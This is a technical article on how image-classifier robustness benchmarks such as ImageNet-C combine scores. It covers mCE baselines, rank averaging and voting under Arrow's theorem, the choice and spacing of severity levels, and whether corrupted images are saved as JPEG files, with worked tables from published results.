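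Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others, as fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise and 60.7% under JPEG compression, so a percentage point of error under JPEG compression adds 1.46 times as much to mCE as one under Gaussian noise.

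This can change the winner, as two constructed models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error under Gaussian noise | 60 | 54 |
| Error under JPEG compression | 40 | 45 |
| Mean error | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| mCE over these two corruptions | 66.8 | 67.5 |

B's error is 6 points lower than A's under noise and 5 points higher under JPEG compression, so B ranks higher if the two corruptions are weighted equally. Weights based on AlexNet's error rates make 5 points of JPEG error count as much as 7.3 points of noise error, which puts A ahead.

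Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong. With that baseline, mCE would equal the plain mean and B would win. Any baseline can put the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice can decide which of two close models ranks higher. Here, A wins with any baseline whose noise error is more than 1.2 times its JPEG error. The order of the arithmetic matters too. B wins if testers add up a model's errors over all corruptions before dividing by the baseline's total, because every corruption then has the same divisor.

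The next table shows how much of the total weight six of the 15 corruptions receive under each score, calculated from AlexNet's published errors.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | Mean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 15.7% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 6.7% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
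| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

Relative mCE has the most uneven weights because it divides by the rise in AlexNet's error, which is only 13 points for brightness. Both mCE and relative mCE give noise the least weight, even when sensor noise is a buyer's main worry.

The choice between mean error and mCE may not affect the ranking of clearly different models. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared seven networks in 2019, and multiplying their published ratios by AlexNet's errors gives approximate error rates. Mean error ranks these networks in the same order as mCE. Neighbours in that ranking are at least two points apart, so modest changes in weight don't reverse them, though they could reverse models with closer scores. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both scores, so readers can check whether the order depends on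 the weights.

Researchers who work with other images often choose another baseline. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN. Relative to that baseline, ConvNeXt scores 0.75 and MnasNet 1.85, although MnasNet's clean accuracy is above 97%. MnasNet's score means that it makes many more errors than the baseline, but the score doesn't measure how many characters it misreads. An accurate baseline can also produce extreme weights. If it gets 2% of images wrong under one corruption and 50% under another, a percentage point of error on the first counts 25 times as much as one on the second.

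*From Code to Field* (2025), on diagnosing disease from photos of mango leaves, uses ResNet101 as the baseline because it had the highest clean error of the models compared. A weak baseline tends to give more equal weights, since its errors are high everywhere. But under this rule, adding a weaker model to the study would change the baseline, which could reverse the order of two models whose own results had not changed. A fixed set of baseline errors avoids this problem. For ImageNet-C, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors to six decimal places, so everyone can use the same weights.

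### How clean accuracy changes the result

Whether image classifiers became more robust between AlexNet and ResNet depends on which score is used. The table gives the 2019 results, with mean error and its increase over clean error calculated from the published figures.

| Network | Clean error | Mean error | Rise | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61.0 | 37.1 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
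| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 64.5 | 38.7 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 66.9 | 36.7 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 70.2 | 42.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 73.8 | 42.8 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 35.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 82.1 | 40.3 | 104.4 | 117.9 |

AlexNet ranks second to last by mCE but first by relative mCE, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.14. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by 19.6 points and mean error on corrupted images fell by 17.9, so the gap between the two error rates hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

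Relative mCE favours models with a high clean error, because they have less accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong equally often on clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is about zero, far better than any network in the table. *RECAP* (2026) shows a milder form of this on corrupted handwritten digits. Its method has the lowest relative mCE in the comparison, 34.1%, but a higher clean error than standard networks such as ResNet-18. Some ratios for single corruptions are negative, which happens when a model makes slightly fewer errors on corrupted digits than on clean ones.

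Relative mCE is still useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a design adds robustness beyond what clean accuracy explains. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). Better clean accuracy can't explain DenseNet-121's advantage on corrupted images. Mean error and mCE are better suited to choosing the model that makes the fewest mistakes.

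*VLM-RobustBench* adjusts for accuracy in another way. It divides each model's loss of accuracy by its visual gain, which is how much better the model answers questions with the image than without it. The result is the share of the image's benefit that is lost, but the divisor differs between models. On one of the two question sets, the average loss works out at about 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.4 for Molmo2-4B, but Qwen3-VL-8B has the better score after the division (5.2% against 5.5%) because its visual gain is larger.

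### Averaging ranks and counting votes

A tester can avoid choosing a baseline by using only the order of the models under each corruption. Rank averaging ranks the models under each corruption, with 1 for the best, and then averages each model's ranks. This is a form of the Borda count, a voting method. Pairwise majority voting ranks one model above another if it has the lower error under more of the corruptions.

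Both methods ignore the size of a lead, so a model that wins by 0.1 points under fog gets the same credit as one that wins by 20. This makes sense when the results have no common unit. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives a constructed example with six tasks, one of which has much larger scores than the rest. The system that is best on that task comes first when scores are summed but last when ranks are used. This argument for ranks is weaker for corruption results, which are all error rates.

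Rank averaging also has a weakness that mean error does not. In this constructed example, the figures are error rates in per cent:

| Corruption | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60 | 62 | 75 |
| Defocus blur | 50 | 53 | 70 |
| JPEG compression | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Fog | 48 | 40 | 44 |
| Contrast | 52 | 45 | 49 |
| Mean error | 50.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 |
| Average rank without C | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
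| Average rank with C | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Without C, A has a better average rank than B. C is worse than B under every corruption, so adding it leaves B's ranks unchanged. But C beats A under fog and contrast, which moves A from second to third place on both and gives B the better average rank. A developer could exploit this by entering a weaker copy of its own model. B has the lowest mean error with or without C, and A beats B in a majority vote by three corruptions to two in both cases.

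The same thing happens with real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on school and university subjects by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Flips of this kind occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

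In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two language systems from a public leaderboard and added the others one at a time. On GLUE, a set of language tasks with 30 systems, the order changed about eight times per run with the Borda count, about three times with a rule based on pairwise wins and losses, and never with mean scores. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) found the same fault in a significance test. Whether the difference between A and B is significant under the test can depend on the other models in the study, so they recommend tests that use only the results of A and B.

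How much rank averaging and mean scores disagree in practice is less clear. Colombo and colleagues found a Kendall's tau between them of 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on its successor SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. Both methods put the same system first on each benchmark, but the third-best system on XTREME by mean score was only sixth by rank averaging. Rofin and colleagues report much lower values, 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE figure looks wrong, because they also report that both methods chose the same top five and the same bottom seven of 22 systems, which would make tau at least about 0.34.

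These data come mainly from language tasks and general machine-learning datasets, not from corruption tests. In the 2019 ImageNet-C results, rank averaging and majority voting both put the seven networks in the same order as mCE. The published ratios can be used to rank the networks under each of the 15 corruptions, because dividing every model's error by the same AlexNet figure does not change the order within a corruption. ResNet-50 comes first under all 15, and VGG-19 with batch normalisation beats ResNet-18 on 12. The seven networks differ widely in quality, however, so this agreement may not hold for a leaderboard of close competitors.

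Voting still requires a choice of weights, because giving each corruption one vote weights them all equally. The noises, blurs and pixelation, which Laugros and colleagues found to overlap heavily, make up eight of the 15 corruptions, so a model that wins those eight wins the vote regardless of its results on the other seven. As a remedy, Rofin and colleagues propose giving each group of related tasks the same total weight. In ImageNet-C, each of the three noises would then count for a third of a vote and each of the four blurs for a quarter.

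### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three models rank A, B, C under noise; B, C, A under blur; and C, A, B under fog. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three corruptions, so no model comes first. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of their 57 subjects.

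Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, shows that no rule for combining rankings avoids every such problem. Applied to corruptions, it concerns five requirements:

- The rule always produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If A is ahead of B under every corruption, A is ahead of B in the result.
- No single corruption always decides the result.
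- The order of A and B in the result depends only on their order under each corruption, not on where other models stand.

Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to rules that combine the model rankings from each corruption into one overall ranking. With at least three models and two corruptions, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions: (1) it always produces a consistent ordering of the models; (2) it works for any set of per-corruption rankings; (3) it ranks one model above another if that model ranks higher under every corruption; (4) no single corruption always determines the result; and (5) the order of any two models depends only on how those two rank against each other under each corruption. Rank averaging breaks the last condition, because adding or removing a third model can change the order of the other two. Majority voting breaks the first, because it can rank model A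 above B, B above C, and C above A.

The theorem shows that any such rule will fail for some combination of rankings, but a particular test may never produce that combination, so the theorem does not make every ranking arbitrary. Gordienko and colleagues prove, for example, that majority voting produces no cycles if no two rankings disagree on more than one pair of models. Across all their combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three accuracy measures and 81% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

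Corruption tests are closer to the case with three accuracy measures, because every corruption result is an error rate. But noise and fog are less alike than those measures, which are nearly duplicates and differ mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer. Nobody appears to have counted cycles in a large corruption test, though anyone with the error table could. If there are cycles, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 general machine-learning datasets, 40 had a consistent order, another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had such a group smaller than the full set of models.

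Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover mean error or mCE, because it applies only to rules that use only the rankings. These scores use the size of each error, so with a fixed baseline a third model cannot change the order of two others. But anyone who uses them must accept that a one-point drop in error under one corruption offsets a rise of a fixed number of points under another.

### One number or a profile

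A single score has practical advantages. If testers fix its formula before they see any results, no developer can later cite whichever corruption suits their model. An average over many corruptions also depends less on chance than one bad result does.

The main objection to averaging is that good results on some corruptions can hide poor results on others. Rofin and colleagues ask whether high performance on other tasks can compensate for low performance on one. It probably can for an app that sorts holiday photos. But a low error on noisy images does not help a vehicle when it has to drive through fog, so the buyer may prefer to rank models by their worst result.

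Average and worst-case rankings can differ a lot. *VLM-RobustBench* tests nine models on 133 alterations, counting each strength separately. On one question set, Molmo2-8B has the third-best average score but the largest single drop in accuracy, 33.9 points. InternVL3.5-4B has the worst average score, but its largest drop is smaller, at 30.5 points. Comparing only the drops exaggerates the difference between the models' worst cases, because Molmo2-8B starts from a higher accuracy. In its worst case, Molmo2-8B still answers 54.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.8% for InternVL3.5-4B, a gap of about 11 questions out of 869.

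*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's error on clean data, its error under the worst fault, and how much that fault degrades its performance. The paper tested models that forecast quantities such as air pollution from sensor readings, and found that the ranking by clean error can differ from the ranking under the worst fault. The data are not images, but the same three figures would suit an image corruption test because they distinguish an accurate but fragile model from an inaccurate but stable one.

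A worst-case ranking still depends on how the tester scales the errors. By raw error rate, VGG-19 with batch normalisation and ResNet-18 both do worst on impulse noise, and VGG-19 has the lower error, about 81% against 84%. As a percentage of AlexNet's error, both do worst on frosted-glass blur, and ResNet-18 has the lower score, 91% against 94%. Raw error tends to select the corruption that is hardest for every model, while dividing by AlexNet's error selects the one where a model has improved least over AlexNet.

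Reporting results by group keeps more of the detail. *VITA* does this for some of its experiments, with separate errors for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. For the same two networks, the approximate group averages are:

| Group | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 76% | 80% |
| Blur | 70% | 71% |
| Weather | 56% | 62% |
| Digital | 59% | 58% |

A buyer can see from this that VGG-19's lead comes mostly from weather and noise. Four figures per model are still easy to compare, but they also hide some differences. The models nearly tie on digital corruptions, yet ResNet-18 leads clearly on pixelation and VGG-19 leads by a smaller margin on contrast, so a buyer who expects low-resolution images would still need the full error table.

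## How many severity levels there are, and how far apart

Each error rate E(f, c) in the scores above is an average over the severity levels of one corruption, so it depends on the severity grid, the set of strengths that the testers apply. A grid has a range from weakest to strongest, a number of levels, and a spacing. For example, a fog test might run from a light haze to fog that hides the object, with three levels or twenty, spaced evenly or clustered near the light end.

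ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five severity levels, and the position of the middle three can affect the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that the corruptions "range from negligible to pulverizing" and that the benchmark therefore assesses each one comprehensively. However, a wide range fixes only the lowest and highest levels, and the other three could lie anywhere between them.

### The average as an area under a curve

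Suppose we plot a model's error under one corruption against the strength of the damage, s. If the testers measure the error at k evenly spaced strengths between a and b, then

(1/k) × Σ E(sᵢ) ≈ (1/(b − a)) × ∫ E(s) ds, from a to b

The right-hand side is the area under the error curve divided by its width, which is the curve's average height. If the levels are unevenly spaced, their average approximates a different quantity:

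∫ E(s) × p(s) ds

Here p(s) is the density of severity levels around strength s. Placing more levels at the weak end gives mild corruption more influence on the average, even though every level has the same weight.

The number of levels determines how well a plain average approximates the area under the performance curve. The average weights all levels equally, but the area under straight lines joining the measured points gives each end level half the weight of a middle one. With three levels, the two ends make up two thirds of the average and half of the area. With 20 levels, they make up 10% of the average and about 5% of the area. Widely spaced levels can also miss the corruption strength at which a model suddenly starts to fail.

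If one model's error curve lies below another's across the whole range, it ranks higher on every grid within that range. This is dominance again, on a continuous scale instead of separate cells. If the curves cross, a tester can make either model rank higher by placing all the levels on one side of the crossing. On a grid that covers both sides, the ranking depends on how large the gaps between the curves are and how many levels fall on each side.

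### A fog test that changes its winner

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives accuracies at each severity level of CIFAR-10-C for three models. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training (training on images with small changes chosen to make the model err), and one was trained on images with random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The table shows the percentage of foggy images that each model labelled correctly.

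| Fog level | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise | Adversarial minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 86.1 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 64.1 | +4.3 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | +6.2 |

The ordinary model is the most accurate at every level, so it ranks first whichever of these levels are averaged. The other two curves cross about halfway between levels 2 and 3, so second place depends on the levels chosen. The next table gives average accuracies calculated from the published figures. For the last row, we estimated the accuracy at "level 1.5" by linear interpolation between levels 1 and 2.

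| Grid | Adversarial | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 5 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Levels 1 to 4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| Levels 1, 3 and 5 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| Levels 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 | 76.1 | 76.5 |

Shortening the range has the largest effect. Without level 5, the adversarially trained model goes from leading by 1.1 points to trailing by 65 correct answers out of 40,000, which is closer to a tie than to a win for the noise-trained model. Dropping level 4 as well gives the noise-trained model a clear lead. Reducing only the number of levels, from five to three, has little effect here. The last row has the same range and number of levels as the first, but its spacing is weighted towards light fog, which puts the noise-trained model ahead.

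A ranking can be stable even when two models' curves cross. The curves of the same two models also cross under the contrast corruption, where the noise-trained model leads by 3.9 points at level 1 and trails at all the others. It loses by 18 points on average and wins only if the testers use level 1 alone. By Foster and colleagues' measure, about 82% of the weight would have to move to level 1 to erase the adversarially trained model's lead under contrast, compared with 19% under fog.

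Ford and colleagues also found that the ranking of two Inception v3 networks on full-sized photographs changes with severity. On the published ImageNet-C files, the version trained on noise beats the ordinary version at fog levels 1 to 3 and loses at levels 4 and 5. Over all five levels the ordinary version leads by 52.4% to 52.3%, but without level 5 it trails by 54.8% to 55.3%. Contrast shows the same pattern. When the researchers applied the two corruptions in memory, though, the ordinary version led at every level. On CIFAR-10-C, the noise-trained model also did relatively well in light fog against the adversarially trained model, but it was worse than the ordinarily trained model at every fog level, so a tester can't infer the shape of the curves from the training method.

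A tester can have a good reason to leave out level 5, the strongest. A corruption is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, and nobody can confirm the label of an object it hides. But the fog figures show that leaving out level 5 can still change the ranking.

### How strong the levels are

The level numbers themselves are only labels. Becker and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, measured how much each level changes a picture. They compared damaged photographs from COCO, a collection used to test object detectors, with the undamaged originals, and averaged three measures over the images:

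- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the two images pixel by pixel. It equals 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel, and a lower value means stronger damage.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small patches. Identical images score 1. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so a higher value means stronger damage.
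- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the distance between a trained neural network's internal responses to the two images. Identical images score 0, and a higher value means stronger damage.

The table gives LPIPS for six of the 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
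| Contrast | 0.171 | 0.242 | 0.339 | 0.489 | 0.598 |
| JPEG compression | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Zoom blur | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.449 |
| Saturation | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

The steps for Gaussian noise are fairly even, between 0.07 and 0.09. For contrast, the step from level 3 to level 4 is twice as large as the step from level 1 to level 2. Corruptions also do different amounts of damage at the same level. JPEG compression at level 5 has almost the same LPIPS as Gaussian noise at level 2, so by this measure a test that uses only level 5 applies noise much more heavily than compression.

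For some corruptions, a higher level does less damage than a lower one. Saturation changes the picture least at level 3, as measured by LPIPS. By all three measures, elastic stretching is strongest at level 2, and level 1 is stronger than level 5. Dropping level 5 to avoid the heaviest damage would therefore keep two levels of elastic stretching that change the picture more. Frost is stronger at level 3 than at level 4 by PSNR and SSIM, but its LPIPS rises at every step.

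Elastic stretching also shows a limit of these measures. It moves parts of the picture, so comparing corresponding pixels can indicate heavy damage even when the object is still easy to recognise. Becker and colleagues also point out that, for object detectors, the boxes marking each object's correct position do not move with the picture, so a detector can lose points for finding an object where it now is.

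Two libraries can also use the same name and the same level numbers for different amounts of damage. Becker and colleagues compared the "Gaussian blur" from ImageNet-C with the one in ARNIQA, a system for judging image quality:

| Level | ImageNet-C, LPIPS | ARNIQA, LPIPS | ImageNet-C, PSNR | ARNIQA, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.000 | 27.5 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.026 | 24.3 | 35.6 |
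| 3 | 0.402 | 0.161 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.491 | 20.8 | 21.3 |

ARNIQA's level 1 makes no measurable change to the picture. Its levels 3 and 4 are about as strong as ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2. ImageNet-C's levels are meant to make models fail, while ARNIQA's come from image-quality research, where researchers choose levels that people can tell apart. If two testers each used a different library and reported a model's average error under "Gaussian blur, levels 1 to 5", they would be averaging over quite different parts of its error curve.

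Some of the other measurements from the ARNIQA set look more like errors than deliberate choices. Four of its 24 distortions, including quantization, have an LPIPS of zero at all five levels. Its JPEG compression has a PSNR of 4.9 decibels at level 1, which is implausibly low for light compression, while the ImageNet-C version has 28.1. The error may be in the code or in the measurement. Testers could catch such problems by measuring the damage before running any models.

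Becker and colleagues caution that their measures are "descriptive rather than predictive", meaning that they quantify how much a picture has changed but not how hard it has become to recognise. In their figures, brightening changes images more than Gaussian noise does at every level, as measured by PSNR, but AlexNet makes far more errors on the noisy images. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, which changes the pixel values a lot but leaves the object's outlines intact.

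They also consider strengths beyond level 5, because a model can stay accurate over the usual range and then fail abruptly. To set levels 6, 7 and so on, they repeatedly add the step between two levels on one of the three scales. Applying a corruption twice is a rough substitute for these levels, which most libraries can't produce. They ask testers who do this to report the results separately.

### Measuring damage on a continuous scale

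Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replace the fixed levels with a continuous scale. They define the visual change in a picture as

Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

VIF stands for visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the damaged version. Δ is 0 for an unchanged picture and 1 when no information survives. To score a model under one corruption, they take these steps:

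1. Pick pictures at random and damage each with a randomly chosen setting of the corruption.
2. Calculate Δ for each damaged picture and group the pictures by this value.
3. Measure the model's accuracy in each group.
4. Fit a smooth curve that can only fall as Δ rises.
5. Take the area under the curve from 0 to 1 as the score.

The random settings produce more pictures at some values of Δ than at others. The curve is less certain where there are few pictures, but those values carry the same weight. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, the placement of the severity levels determines which part of the curve counts most.

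To find which part of the scale the pictures covered, Shen and colleagues divided it into 40 equal intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures.

| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
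| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise has almost no pictures with a Δ below 0.5. Even its lightest level removes about half of the visual information by this measure, so the results give little information about models' accuracy under faint noise. The new test also has gaps for shot and impulse noise, because the noise grows exponentially with the setting in the code and evenly spread settings rarely produce faint noise. The fitted curve fills those gaps using the model's known accuracy on undamaged pictures.

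The change of scale reordered some of the 21 models. SIN was trained only on the stylized images described earlier, while SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but SIN_IN_IN has the larger area under its curve on the continuous scale. Two versions of another model, NoisyMix, are almost level on ImageNet-C, but the newer one leads on the continuous scale. Shen and colleagues attribute both results to ImageNet-C's lack of light noise. This is plausible, since a model trained only on stylized images would probably do worse on nearly clean ones. But the two tests also use different sets of corrupted images, so the range of noise levels may not be the only cause.

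The study also compared the models with people. A total of 7,718 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, giving about 70,000 answers on damaged pictures. No model matched human accuracy over the whole scale, and blur left the largest gap. The study calculates how much of the area under the human accuracy curve also lies under the model's curve. For an ordinary ResNet-50, that share is 57% under frosted-glass blur and 52% under frost.

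The three best models beat people under Gaussian noise only where Δ was above 0.85, so whether a model counts as better than people can depend on whether the grid reaches that far. Comparisons between models can also depend on the grid's range. Under uniform noise, DeiT-B, the larger of two vision transformers, is more accurate than DeiT-S up to a Δ of about 0.8 and much less accurate beyond it.

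Covering the whole scale can have drawbacks. In the noise tests, human accuracy starts to fall quickly at a Δ of about 0.8, so a fifth of each model's score comes from pictures that people find hard to recognise. A buyer who would switch to another sensor in such conditions has little reason to count them. VIF also doesn't work for corruptions that move parts of the picture, so elastic stretching would need a different scale.

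### Ways to space the levels

To space severity levels evenly, the tester must first choose what to measure the spacing in. The simplest choice is a parameter in the code, such as the width of a blur or the amount of added brightness, which takes little computation and is easy to repeat exactly. But Shen and colleagues note that one setting can affect different pictures in opposite ways, because extra brightness makes a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to see. A setting's effect can also change with image size. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) uses a ready-made set of small corrupted images because shrinking the ImageNet-C pictures could have altered the effect of the corruptions.

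Testers can match levels across libraries if the levels are spaced by image distortion, such as in equal steps of LPIPS. In the Gaussian blur example, a tester could pair ARNIQA's level 3 with ImageNet-C's level 1. The matched levels would still differ in difficulty if the measure doesn't track how recognisable objects remain, as is the case with PSNR when brightness changes.

Shen and colleagues set severity levels with a formula that approximates perceived quality, which takes little effort once the code exists. A tester could instead place the levels at equal drops in measured human accuracy. People stay accurate under light damage and then get worse quickly, so most of those levels would fall among heavily damaged pictures. Collecting human answers is expensive, but people performed about equally well under shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise at the same Δ, so one set of answers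 could cover all four. Model results can't be reused this way, because most models did better under uniform than Gaussian noise when the damage was heavy.

A reference model's accuracy is a more direct guide to difficulty. Mintun and colleagues used this approach to make their new list about as hard as ImageNet-C. Using it to set the levels within one corruption can move them a long way. In the CIFAR-10-C fog test, the ordinary model's accuracy falls by less than one point between levels 1 and 3 but by 15 points between levels 4 and 5. If we place five levels at equal drops in its accuracy, the last four fall beyond the old level 4. The adversarially trained model's lead over the noise-trained one then grows from 1.1 points to about 3.3, assuming accuracy changes linearly between the measured points.

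The drawback is that the test can be biased against the reference model. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a clear case. ImageNet-O, which tests whether classifiers notice unfamiliar kinds of object, uses images chosen because they had fooled ResNet-50. ResNet-50 came last of the 525 models that Galil and colleagues ran on it. Models that share the reference model's weaknesses may also rank too low. Li and colleagues partly avoided this in *LAION-C* by using people as well as one vision transformer to set the corruption strengths, though the choice of transformer still matters.

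Weighting severity levels by how often they occur in use answers the buyer's question most directly. If light fog is much more common than heavy fog where a camera will work, the light levels should count for more. Suppose that the five fog levels in the CIFAR-10-C test, from lightest to heaviest, make up 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of foggy images. The noise-trained model then beats the adversarially trained one by 82.4% to 81.0%. Shen and colleagues allow for such weights in their score and give the example of favouring heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic. The frequencies are difficult to get because they require a record of conditions at the site and a way to match real fog to a level of artificial fog.

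A tester can also avoid averaging over levels by measuring how much damage a model tolerates before its accuracy falls below a set limit. Ford and colleagues similarly find, for single images, the strength of noise at which a model errs on 1% of random draws. The ranking then depends on the limit instead of the grid of severity levels. In the fog example, the noise-trained model tolerates denser fog if the required accuracy is above about 82%, and the adversarially trained model does if it is below that. A buyer may find it easier to justify a minimum accuracy than a set of weights for the severity levels.

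### Rankings at eleven levels

The examples so far are pairs of models whose order is known to change. Across many models, the order may be much more stable. The best evidence comes from Galil and colleagues, who tested whether classifiers can detect objects from classes absent from their training, which is a different task from recognising damaged images. A model does well if it is less confident about pictures of unseen classes than of known ones.

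Their difficulty levels run from 0 to 10. For each model, they sorted the unseen classes by the model's average confidence on pictures of each class. They then took 11 groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at equal intervals along that order, from the easiest for the model to detect to the hardest. They ranked all 525 models at each level and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings.

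| Levels compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.965 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.993 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.961 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.812 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.846 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.576 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.376 |

Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing the best model. In support of this, one vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, ranks first at all 11 levels, and the rankings at neighbouring levels are very highly correlated up to level 9. But the ranking at level 10 differs noticeably from the one at level 9 and is only weakly related to the one at level 0. One version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, beats 96% of the other models on average but falls below the median at level 10. Anyone choosing a model for the hardest cases would therefore need to test on those cases separately.

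It is unclear how far these results carry over to corruptions. The 525 models vary widely in quality, which tends to raise correlations, whereas buyers often choose among a few close competitors. Galil and colleagues built the levels separately for each model, so level 5 contains different classes for different models. In a corruption test, every model is given the same corruptions, and a model trained on noise can have an advantage at some strengths but not others. Testers can check this for their own models by using the error tables to calculate correlations between severity levels separately for each corruption. Averaging over the corruptions first could hide changes in rank, because two models may swap places in one direction under one corruption and in the other direction under another.

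## Whether corrupted images are saved as JPEG files

Two testers can apply the same corruption at the same severity level and still give their models different pixels if one of them saves the corrupted images as JPEG files first. JPEG is a lossy format, which makes files smaller by discarding detail that people rarely notice. Computing corruptions in memory and passing the images directly to the model avoids this extra compression.

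ImageNet-C's published images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. The same is true of the other 14 corruptions, and images with the JPEG corruption are compressed twice. Each of the 75 cells in the error table therefore measures error on images that were corrupted and then compressed.

### How JPEG compression works

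Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022), in *Know Your Library*, describe the steps that an encoder takes:

1. **Colour conversion.** The encoder replaces the red, green and blue values with one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. **Chroma subsampling.** It stores the colour channels at lower resolution, because eyes are less sensitive to colour than to brightness. The most common setting, called 4:2:0, keeps one value per colour channel for every square of four pixels.
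3. **Blocks.** It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. **Cosine transform.** It rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat shade to a very fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is called its coefficient.
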